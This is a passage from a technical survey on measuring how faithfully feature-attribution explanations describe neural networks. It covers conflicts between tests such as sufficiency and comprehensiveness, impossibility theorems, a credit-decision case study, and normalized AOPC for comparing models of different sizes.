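|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 |
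| LAX | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |

Grad-CAM separates useful from useless pixels slightly better, and LAX scores higher only because it highlights less. On a set of bird photographs, however, the two highlight almost the same share of the image and LAX still scores higher (0.18 to −0.019), so highlighting less isn't its only advantage. But LAX is trained toward the same two goals that MSI measures, so a high MSI is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

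A faithfulness score should penalize a larger map only for highlighting pixels the network doesn't use, because highlighting those misdescribes the network. But MSI subtracts the same amount for every highlighted pixel, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose an image has four equal quarters, each containing a clue that is enough for the right answer, and the network responds to all four clues alike and fails on a blank image. A map that highlights all four quarters scores $1 - 1 = 0$. A map that highlights only one scores $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$, although it leaves out three clues that the network uses just as much. If each clue covered only 5% of the image and the maps highlighted only the clues, the complete map would score 0.80 and the partial one 0.45. The ranking depends on the size of the clues, which has nothing to do with how accurately either map describes the network.

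A compact map is easier to read and may be more useful for many purposes. Singh and colleagues present their score as closer to human intuitions about good explanations, but that is a claim about plausibility. A penalty that applied only to pixels the network ignores would be easier to defend.

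## Why do tests of faithfulness disagree, and how can one be chosen?

Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of two features, $x_1$ or $x_2$, is present, and 0 otherwise. The input contains both, and an explanation names only $x_1$. Keeping $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Removing $x_1$ also leaves the output at 1, because $x_2$ is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst score this network allows. If the network instead needs both features, keeping $x_1$ alone and removing it both give an output of 0, so sufficiency is as bad as possible and comprehensiveness is perfect.

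An explanation that names both features scores perfectly on both tests for either network. That avoids the conflict, but the scores are the same whether the network needs one feature or two.

A single model can contain both patterns. Take

$$f(x) = 0.6\,[x_1 \text{ or } x_2] + 0.4\,[x_3 \text{ and } x_4]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With all four features present, the output is 1.

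| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$ as an explanation, while comprehensiveness ranks them in the opposite order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines two tests as rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. The paper proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another. The proof uses a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the output, so the conflict doesn't depend on erratic behaviour. But one example is enough to meet the definition, so the proof doesn't show how often the tests conflict on real networks.

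### Three choices in every test

To find where the tests part ways, Shanklin and colleagues write each of them in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, and $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $x'$ the tester compares with the original $x$. The rule $\ell$ scores the network's response to each comparison $\omega$, giving a higher score when the response supports the explanation. Then $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging.

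For infidelity, $x'$ is $x - I$ for a random change $I$, $\ell$ is minus the squared difference between the actual fall in output and the fall implied by the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the mean. Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, and its $\ell$ is the fall in output. The explanation therefore supplies a prediction to check in infidelity, whereas in comprehensiveness it determines which input to try.

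Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight tests in this way, and each rebuilt test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them are:

| Test | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random change | fall close to the implied fall | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random set of features replaced | larger falls for sets with larger total attribution | correlation |
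| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | large fall | single comparison |
| AOPC | top features removed, in sets of increasing size | large fall | mean |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | output stays high | single comparison |

AOPC and comprehensiveness reward the same response from the network and differ only in the inputs they compare, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both the response they reward and the inputs they compare. This way of classifying tests does not cover those that retrain the network, such as ROAR, because retraining changes the network as well as the input.

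### One requirement with missing details

Shanklin and colleagues favour the explanation that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves some details open, and each test fills them in differently. The disagreement doesn't come from designers having different concepts of faithfulness, because all eight tests judge an explanation against the network's outputs. It doesn't come from measurement error either, because each test would compute a different quantity even if everyone ran it perfectly.

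They also argue that only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of features isn't one. A reader may take "$x_1$" to mean that the output depends on $x_1$ or that $x_1$ is enough to produce it. In the network that needs only one of its two features, $x_1$ is enough, but the output doesn't depend on it. Comprehensiveness checks for dependence and sufficiency checks whether the feature is enough, so each test gives the right answer for what it checks.

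This argument is convincing for tests that compare outputs, but it gives weaker support to the claim that people share one concept of faithfulness, because the scheme admits no other kind of test. For example, one program might compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$" by checking $x_1$ first and reading $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is absent, while a second program checks them in the opposite order. The two programs give the same output for every input, so every test in the scheme gives an explanation the same score for both. Someone who wants to know which steps each program took would insist on a different explanation for each. Shanklin and colleagues mention this rival conception of faithfulness and limit their conclusion to the kinds of tests they examined.

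### Reasons for refusing credit

If the details of a faithfulness test are open, the setting in which people use the explanation may settle them. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to US lending. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful would therefore break the rule.

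Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons:

1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability.
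4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the reasons that do best on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the setting justifies that test.

For the reference profile, it largely does. The letter explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualifies. One example method in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. A close comparison also helps applicants see where they fell short, one of the law's purposes. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

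The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the application.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
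| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help more. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. As in the "or" network, if either of two factors can trigger a penalty and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is counted as contributing to it.

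The rule also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, but that doesn't help without a definition of "principal". The case study supports the view that purpose can narrow the choice of test, but also shows that even detailed regulation can let the lender make the choice that affects the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues examine only which inputs the test compares and leave the other two choices for later work.

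### How consistent are the scores?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues measured disagreement between faithfulness tests on a real network. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

They ran AOPC in the usual order and then in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should lower the output slowly. The two orders gave opposite rankings. When they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the input came first in the usual order and last in reverse, where the edge detector was among the two best. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that a classifier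 needs. A good score in the reverse order is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network.

The replacement colour also mattered. When removed pixels were filled with random colours instead of the average colour, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, came top in the test that removed the highest-ranked pixels first. Even with the same order of removal, the rank correlation between individual images' scores under the two replacements was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the explanation method. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that the rankings of methods from deletion and insertion tests depend heavily on the baseline, the value that replaces removed pixels.

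Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a test ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. They treated each image as a judge and computed Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the judges' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of any test was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37.

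When agreement between images is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its explanation of a particular image is faithful. Low agreement doesn't prove that the test is wrong, since one method may really be more faithful for frogs and another for trucks. The study used one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate.

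Tests of written explanations, in which a language model gives its reasons in words, don't agree any better. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations from four language models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite results in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

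### Can a test recognise a bad explanation?

Disagreement shows that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but it doesn't identify a bad test. To identify one, researchers need pairs of explanations where they already know which is better.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a test as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

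$$D = P(\text{test ranks } u \text{ above } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v)$$

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they compared a real explanation $u$ with a random one $v$. $u$ came from LIME, word-by-word deletion, the gradient or Integrated Gradients, while $v$ gave every word a random score. They made 8,000 such pairs for each of three text datasets and two networks, BERT (a transformer) and a small convolutional network.

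| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity: correlation of importance with the output as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

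The last figure looks worse than it is because removing one word rarely changes the label, so the real and the random explanation usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. Each needs at most five runs of the network, whereas the two correlation tests need one run per word.

Even the best test ranked random numbers at least as high as a real explanation in about a quarter of the pairs. The comparison assumes that real explanations are better than random numbers, but on some inputs they may not be, so some of these rankings may be correct. The comparison could also favour comprehensiveness, because word-by-word deletion works much like it. A test that ranks random numbers below real explanations may still be bad at ranking two real explanations. For one film review, LIME ranked last of four methods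 on sufficiency but first on the number of words to remove before the label changes.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations, using edited models to establish which explanation is faithful. If a model has stored that Rihanna is a singer and therefore answers that she isn't a researcher, an explanation that mentions singing should score higher than one that doesn't. Another way to avoid the assumption is to use a model whose workings are visible. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied four tests to decision trees and their exact explanations. According to Selbæk and Hammer's summary in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the tests failed to recover the correct scores even for these models.

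Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations on 13 tabular datasets. They expressed each explanation as a set of curves, one per feature, showing the feature's effect at each of its values. They then added increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values. The table shows how often each test ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, where 0.5 is chance. Noise is measured in multiples of the curve's amplitude.

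| Test | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Their own proposal, "rebuilding the predictions", adds up the effects in the curves and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's output on new data. They acknowledge that it is no better than faithfulness correlation and that damaging the curves may favour tests that use them.

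Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and both usually scored the damaged explanation better. Noise tends to inflate a feature by chance, which makes the explanation look more focused. This is strong evidence against treating compactness as a sign of faithfulness.

Max-sensitivity does well in the table because it penalises explanations that change when the input changes slightly, and both kinds of damage make the curves jagged. This has little to do with faithfulness, since an explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score whatever the model did.

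Infidelity may have failed on shuffled curves partly because it didn't suit the explanations being tested. Selbæk and Hammer used small random changes to the input, so the test treats each attribution as a slope. Their attributions are instead contributions measured from a baseline, in this case an average. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 5$ with a baseline of 0, the contribution is 10. Lowering $x$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.2, but infidelity multiplies the attribution by the change, which predicts a fall of 1. If so, correct explanations scored poorly because they were contributions rather than slopes. Replacing features with their baseline values would have been a fairer test.

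### Questions that some methods can't answer

This kind of mismatch can be impossible to repair. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably answer questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

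$$f_A(x) = 0.5x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both models' outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input. A complete method's attributions must add up to this change, so any such method gives the feature an attribution of 0.5 in both cases. Yet at $x = 1$, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling.

The theorem extends this to many features under these conditions:

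- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside that neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

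Now let a user choose any rule for deciding from the attribution which of two behaviours a model has. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with one behaviour, and the sensitivity the same for the other behaviour. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

This is a worst-case result over all possible models, and training may rarely produce the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.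 The image tests concerned single pixels, a finer level of detail than most people expect from a heatmap, so the results may not apply to whole regions.

The theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient shows how the output responds, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at that input. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. If there is a limit to how steeply the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, but the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms.

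*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It addresses this limit by giving attributions to groups of features instead of single ones.

For both $f_A$ and $f_B$, the Integrated Gradients attribution of 0.5 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, so the theorem doesn't make the method unfaithful. The attribution is wrong only if it is read as the effect of small changes near the input.

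### Choosing a test

Some researchers would still prefer a single definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of changes that the model met in training. This standard is sensible, but evaluators must still choose which changes to test, including whether to remove a feature (comprehensiveness) or keep only that feature (sufficiency).

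There is a stronger case that some tests are wrong. Selbæk and Hammer argue that a test doesn't measure faithfulness if it ranks a shuffled explanation above an intact one. No purpose could justify using sparseness to measure faithfulness, for example. With infidelity, one first has to check whether the test and the explanation concern the same kind of change.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several tests and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder for developers to pick whichever test gives their preferred method the best score, which is a real danger if they choose tests by purpose alone. But averaging the scores would be a mistake. For the "or" network, averaging a perfect sufficiency score with a zero comprehensiveness score would make the explanation look mediocre, while the separate scores show that $x_1$ is enough and that something else is too.

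It is better to write down what the explanation should establish before looking at any scores, and to choose the comparisons accordingly. A hospital that wants to know whether a network depends on the marker in the corner of an X-ray needs a test of dependence that replaces parts of the image with content found in real X-rays. It should also confirm that the test detects deliberate damage to explanations of its own network, since a test that works on film reviews may fail on X-rays. But the hospital may not need an attribution for a question this specific, because it can answer it directly by swapping the markers between patients, as researchers did with the COVID-19 networks.

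## Can faithfulness scores be compared between small and large models?

The tests described so far compare explanations of a single network. A study of model scale instead applies one explanation method to different networks and treats a higher score as a sign of more faithful explanations. This is valid only if equally accurate explanations of two networks get equal scores. *Normalized AOPC* shows that such explanations often get different scores, even for models with four features.

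### Exact explanations, different scores

Compare the toy model from the earlier sections, now called $f_1$, with a second linear model, $f_2$:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2(x) = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With the same input and baseline as before, both output 1, and the weights are the exact attributions. Comprehensiveness is here the average fall in output over four removals, starting with the most important feature. Sufficiency is the same average starting with the least important one, so lower is better. (The AOPC of 0.60 given earlier for $f_1$ also counted the starting point, where the fall is zero.)

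| Model | Removed first | None removed | One | Two | Three | All | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | most important | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | most important | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$ | least important | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ | least important | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

The explanation of $f_2$ scores better on both tests only because $f_2$ relies mainly on one feature. Even if the explanation listed its top two features in the wrong order, it would score 0.775 on comprehensiveness, still higher than the exact explanation of $f_1$.

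Interactions between features also shift the scores. Consider

$$f_3(x) = 0.7\,[x_1 \text{ or } x_2] + 0.3\,[x_3 \text{ or } x_4], \qquad f_4(x) = 0.7\,[x_1 \text{ and } x_2] + 0.3\,[x_3 \text{ and } x_4]$$

As with the earlier "or" network, removing $x_1$ alone from $f_3$ does not change the output. The best order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and the total falls after each removal are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.60. For $f_4$, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.7 and removing $x_3$ next takes away the rest, so the best possible score is 0.925. The worst possible order for $f_4$ scores 0.65, so even the worst explanation of this AND model scores higher than the best explanation of the OR model, $f_3$.

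### Putting the scores on one scale

The proposed correction uses the lowest score $L$ and the highest score $U$ that any order of removal can reach for the given model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - L}{U - L}$$

The paper's printed equation has $U$ in the numerator, which would give a perfect explanation a comprehensiveness of 0. The paper's algorithm subtracts $L$, as the formula here does. With $L$ subtracted, the exact explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get the best possible scores, 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. The mistaken explanation of $f_2$ gets a lower comprehensiveness of 0.77.

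Finding $L$ and $U$ takes a lot of computation. AOPC takes $N$ runs of the model for $N$ features, whereas an exhaustive search for $L$ and $U$ tries all $N!$ orders, about 479 million for a 12-word text. Much of this work is repeated, because the output depends only on which words are missing. Storing the results cuts the search to 4,096 runs for 12 words, but it is still infeasible for 100 words.

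Beam search is the practical alternative. It builds orders one word at a time, trying every remaining word as the next one and keeping only the $B$ best orders at each step. A second search, which keeps the worst orders, finds $L$. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model. With $B = 5$, BERT took about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text on an A100 graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 512-token text would take about twelve hours with an 8-billion-parameter model.

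Models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles, needed a beam width of 1,000 for the limits to settle. The researchers suspect that the output changes only when several words are removed together. In the OR model, for example, removing any single input has no effect, so a search with a narrow beam has no basis for choosing which removals to pursue. Too narrow a beam underestimates the range, so using the same width for small and large models would distort the comparison if large models need wider beams.

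### Twelve language models

*Normalized AOPC* tested the correction with eight explanation methods on five datasets and twelve language models, all versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was typically about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 is therefore nearly as good as possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

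The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, between the model rankings before and after normalisation. It is 1 if no pair of models changes places. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that change places is $(1-\tau)/2$.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 |
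| SNLI, pairs of sentences | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The correction reversed about 38% of the comprehensiveness comparisons between models on AG-News and about 4% on IMDB. The AG-News and SNLI results involve only three models each, so their exact values mean little. Rankings of explanation methods within a model were more stable, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. The correction can't reorder methods on a single input, because it subtracts and divides by the same numbers for each method. Rankings can change only through averaging over inputs with different ranges.

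The paper counts eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared raw scores across models, and their conclusions may need to be rechecked. But the models it tested had only 66 to 124 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how the limits change with model size.

### Differences that remain after normalisation

On Yelp, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT and 0.44 for a RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB and listed at 110 million parameters. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as that features act independently, but they didn't test this.

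The OR and AND models show how that could happen. Their Shapley values are identical, $(0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15)$, and correct for both. Removing the features in that order gives these comprehensiveness scores, next to the average for a random order:

| Model | Random, raw | Shapley, raw | Random, normalised | Shapley, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, $f_3$ | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1 |
| AND, $f_4$ | 0.833 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

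The Shapley order is perfect for the OR model. For the AND model, it removes $x_2$ second, which doesn't change the output because $x_1$ is already gone, and the score of 0.73 is barely above chance. On sufficiency the pattern reverses, and the AND model gets the perfect score. Normalisation gives the best and worst orders the same scores in every model, but the scores for chance and for correct Shapley values can still differ between models. If larger models combine features differently from smaller ones, their normalised scores could change even if the explanations stay just as accurate.

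Comparing with random removal takes little compute and addresses part of this problem. *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026), which studies networks that reconstruct satellite images hidden by cloud, subtracts the AOPC of random removal under the same replacement and reports a confidence interval for the difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses a random baseline, altering the same number of tokens as the explanations do. A random baseline shows whether an explanation carries any information, but how far a score can rise above chance still differs between models. Random removal averages 0.625 for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, so exact explanations beat it by 0.125 and 0.275, respectively.

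Normalisation also becomes unstable when the range is small. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports this for a related score, which measures how well a small part of a network reproduces the whole network's behaviour. A perfect match should score 1, but one example scored 2.15 because the denominator was only about 0.12. Similarly, if no order of removal changes a model's output much, $U - L$ is tiny and small fluctuations dominate the normalised score.

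### Little use of the correction so far

Several later studies do not normalise by the model's limits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Five of the researchers had also worked on *Normalized AOPC*, but here they divide the falls by the original output $f(x)$. This leaves $f_1$ and $f_2$ at 0.75 and 0.90 because both start at 1. The researchers acknowledge the problem when comparing layers, where scores worsened towards the top of each network. They leave open whether the attributions became less faithful or the limits changed.

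*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lists normalised AOPC among its measures but describes it as the plain average fall. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, uses the area between the two removal curves. That doesn't solve the problem either, because exact explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ would score 0.25 and 0.55.

Raw scores vary a lot between large models, so it would be rash to infer a trend in faithfulness from them. In *Noiser* (2025), occlusion's score on one variant of sufficiency, measured on the same dataset, was 2.61 for a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.37 for a Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 1.30 for a Gemma 2 with 9 billion.

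### Confidence, accuracy and missing input

A more confident model can score worse because of arithmetic alone. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for its label are 2, and removing the top word halves them to 1. The probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop of 0.15. If all the model's log-odds are multiplied by 3, it predicts the same labels from the same features, but the same removal lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045. Normalised AOPC corrects for changes that scale every drop by the same factor, but multiplying the log-odds scales each drop differently. Calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right, can therefore change the score even when the ranking of features stays the same.

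The model's answer to an empty input matters too. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that a classifier of Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" when it saw no text at all. For comments that it labelled "no attack", an explanation containing no words was therefore almost perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by dividing by the "null difference", the fall in probability from the full text to the empty one:

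$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \text{ without the named words})}{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \text{empty input})}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted label, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopted this approach, using a sequence of zeros as the empty input. The approach corrects for a model's default answer but not for the number of features the model uses. The null difference is 1 for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, so their scores still differ.

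Carton and colleagues also compared different models using the same highlighted words, which people had marked. On five of six datasets, these words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler models, although RoBERTa was generally the most accurate. The stronger models did better on comprehensiveness. The marked words may really have mattered more to some models than to others, but the opposite results show that the choice of test could easily determine the direction of a trend. The scores also kept changing within a single training run after accuracy had leveled off.

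Restricting a study to inputs that every model classifies correctly, as Edin and colleagues describe doing, removes some but not all of the effect of accuracy. Their smallest Llama model labelled every film review positive, so it was right about positive reviews without having to tell them from negative ones.

"Removing a word" can also mean different things for different models. *NormXLogit* (2024) replaces words with a mask token in models trained with one, and deletes them in models such as Llama 2 that have none. *Normalized AOPC* replaced words with an end-of-text marker for GPT-2, and the model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on SNLI were about equal. The researchers suspect that the marker disrupted the model in mid-sentence regardless of which word it replaced. Models can also divide the same text into different features. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*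 reports that GPT-Neo splits the word "Sentence" into two tokens where other models use one, and that the word gets a lower attribution in GPT-Neo.

### Conditions for a sound comparison

A comparison across sizes should meet these conditions:

- The networks should share an architecture and training data, with several training runs at each size. If two networks of equal size can differ by 0.31, a single small network and a single large one can't show an effect of size.
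- All networks should explain the same label on the same inputs. Researchers should also compare inputs on which the networks are about equally confident, since a shared correct answer doesn't ensure that.
- The features should be whole words or fixed areas of an image, whatever tokens or patches a network uses internally. Each step should remove the same amount. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar correction between explanation methods, because some lose more of the input than others in the same test.
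- Every network should be able to handle the replacement. Researchers can fine-tune all of them on incomplete inputs and then check how accuracy falls under random removal.
- Reports should give the raw score, its lowest and highest possible values and the score of random removal, for comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately. The rule for inputs with a very small range should be fixed in advance. Where the full search costs too much, a sample of short inputs can at least show whether the limits shift with size.
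- The uncertainty should cover differences between training runs as well as between inputs. A thousand texts give a precise average for one network, but they don't show what another network of the same size would score.

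## Do explanations of larger vision models get better?

No study has found that explanations of vision networks improve reliably as the networks grow, and in the most direct test of faithfulness, explanations got worse as the networks got deeper. But the studies measure different things. Some check whether an explanation map falls inside a marked region or agrees with what people find important. Others delete part of the image, or ask people to predict what an internal part of the network responds to.

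### Eleven networks and three sets of masks

Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 networks from three families. The ResNets had 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, and the DenseNets had 121, 169 and 201. DenseNets are convolutional networks in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The two vision transformers were ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. The networks ranged from 6.9 million parameters (DenseNet-121) to 302.8 million (ViT-L/16). They trained seven networks from scratch. The two transformers, a second ResNet-50 and a second DenseNet-121 started from weights learned on other images.

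The team trained each network to classify greyscale images into two classes on each of three datasets. These were chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays with and without pneumothorax. They repeated the training with three random seeds per dataset, for a total of 99 runs, and explained 200 test images per run with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation. They scored each explanation map by Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA), the share of its top-ranked pixels inside the mask, and by their own Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP), which also uses the signs of the attributions.

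Cedro and Chlebus compared networks of different sizes across three model families, three datasets, five explanation methods and two measures, for a total of 90 comparisons. After correction for multiple testing, 42 of these showed a significant difference, and the largest network scored highest in 11 of the 42 (26%). The paper reports that when differences are significant, the largest models score highest in only 12% of the comparisons, but that figure is 11 as a share of all 90.

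Even 26% is hard to interpret without knowing what luck would produce. If size made no difference to the order, the largest of four ResNets would come first a quarter of the time, the largest of three DenseNets a third of the time, and the larger transformer half the time. The significant comparisons include 19 for ResNets, 13 for DenseNets and 10 for transformers, so the expected number is

$$\frac{19}{4} + \frac{13}{3} + \frac{10}{2} \approx 14$$

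Eleven is a little below that, which is no evidence that large networks do better and only very weak evidence that they do worse.

The differences were also small. Among ResNets and DenseNets, network size accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores, and usually 2% or less. With 600 images per network, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Those 600 images also come from only three training runs, so a quirk of one run can look like an effect of size.

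Six of the 11 wins for the largest network are especially weak. They are DPP scores for gradient-based methods on the COVID-19 images, where the winning averages were between 0.498 and 0.503 and the chance level is 0.5. With GradientSHAP, for example, ViT-L/16 scored 0.499 and ViT-B/16 scored 0.495, so the larger network won only because its score was closer to chance.

### How much did the scores register?

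The same problem affects much of the study. The chance level of RRA is the share of the image that the mask covers, and many scores are close to it:

| Dataset | Average mask share (chance) | Lowest and highest average RRA |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 |
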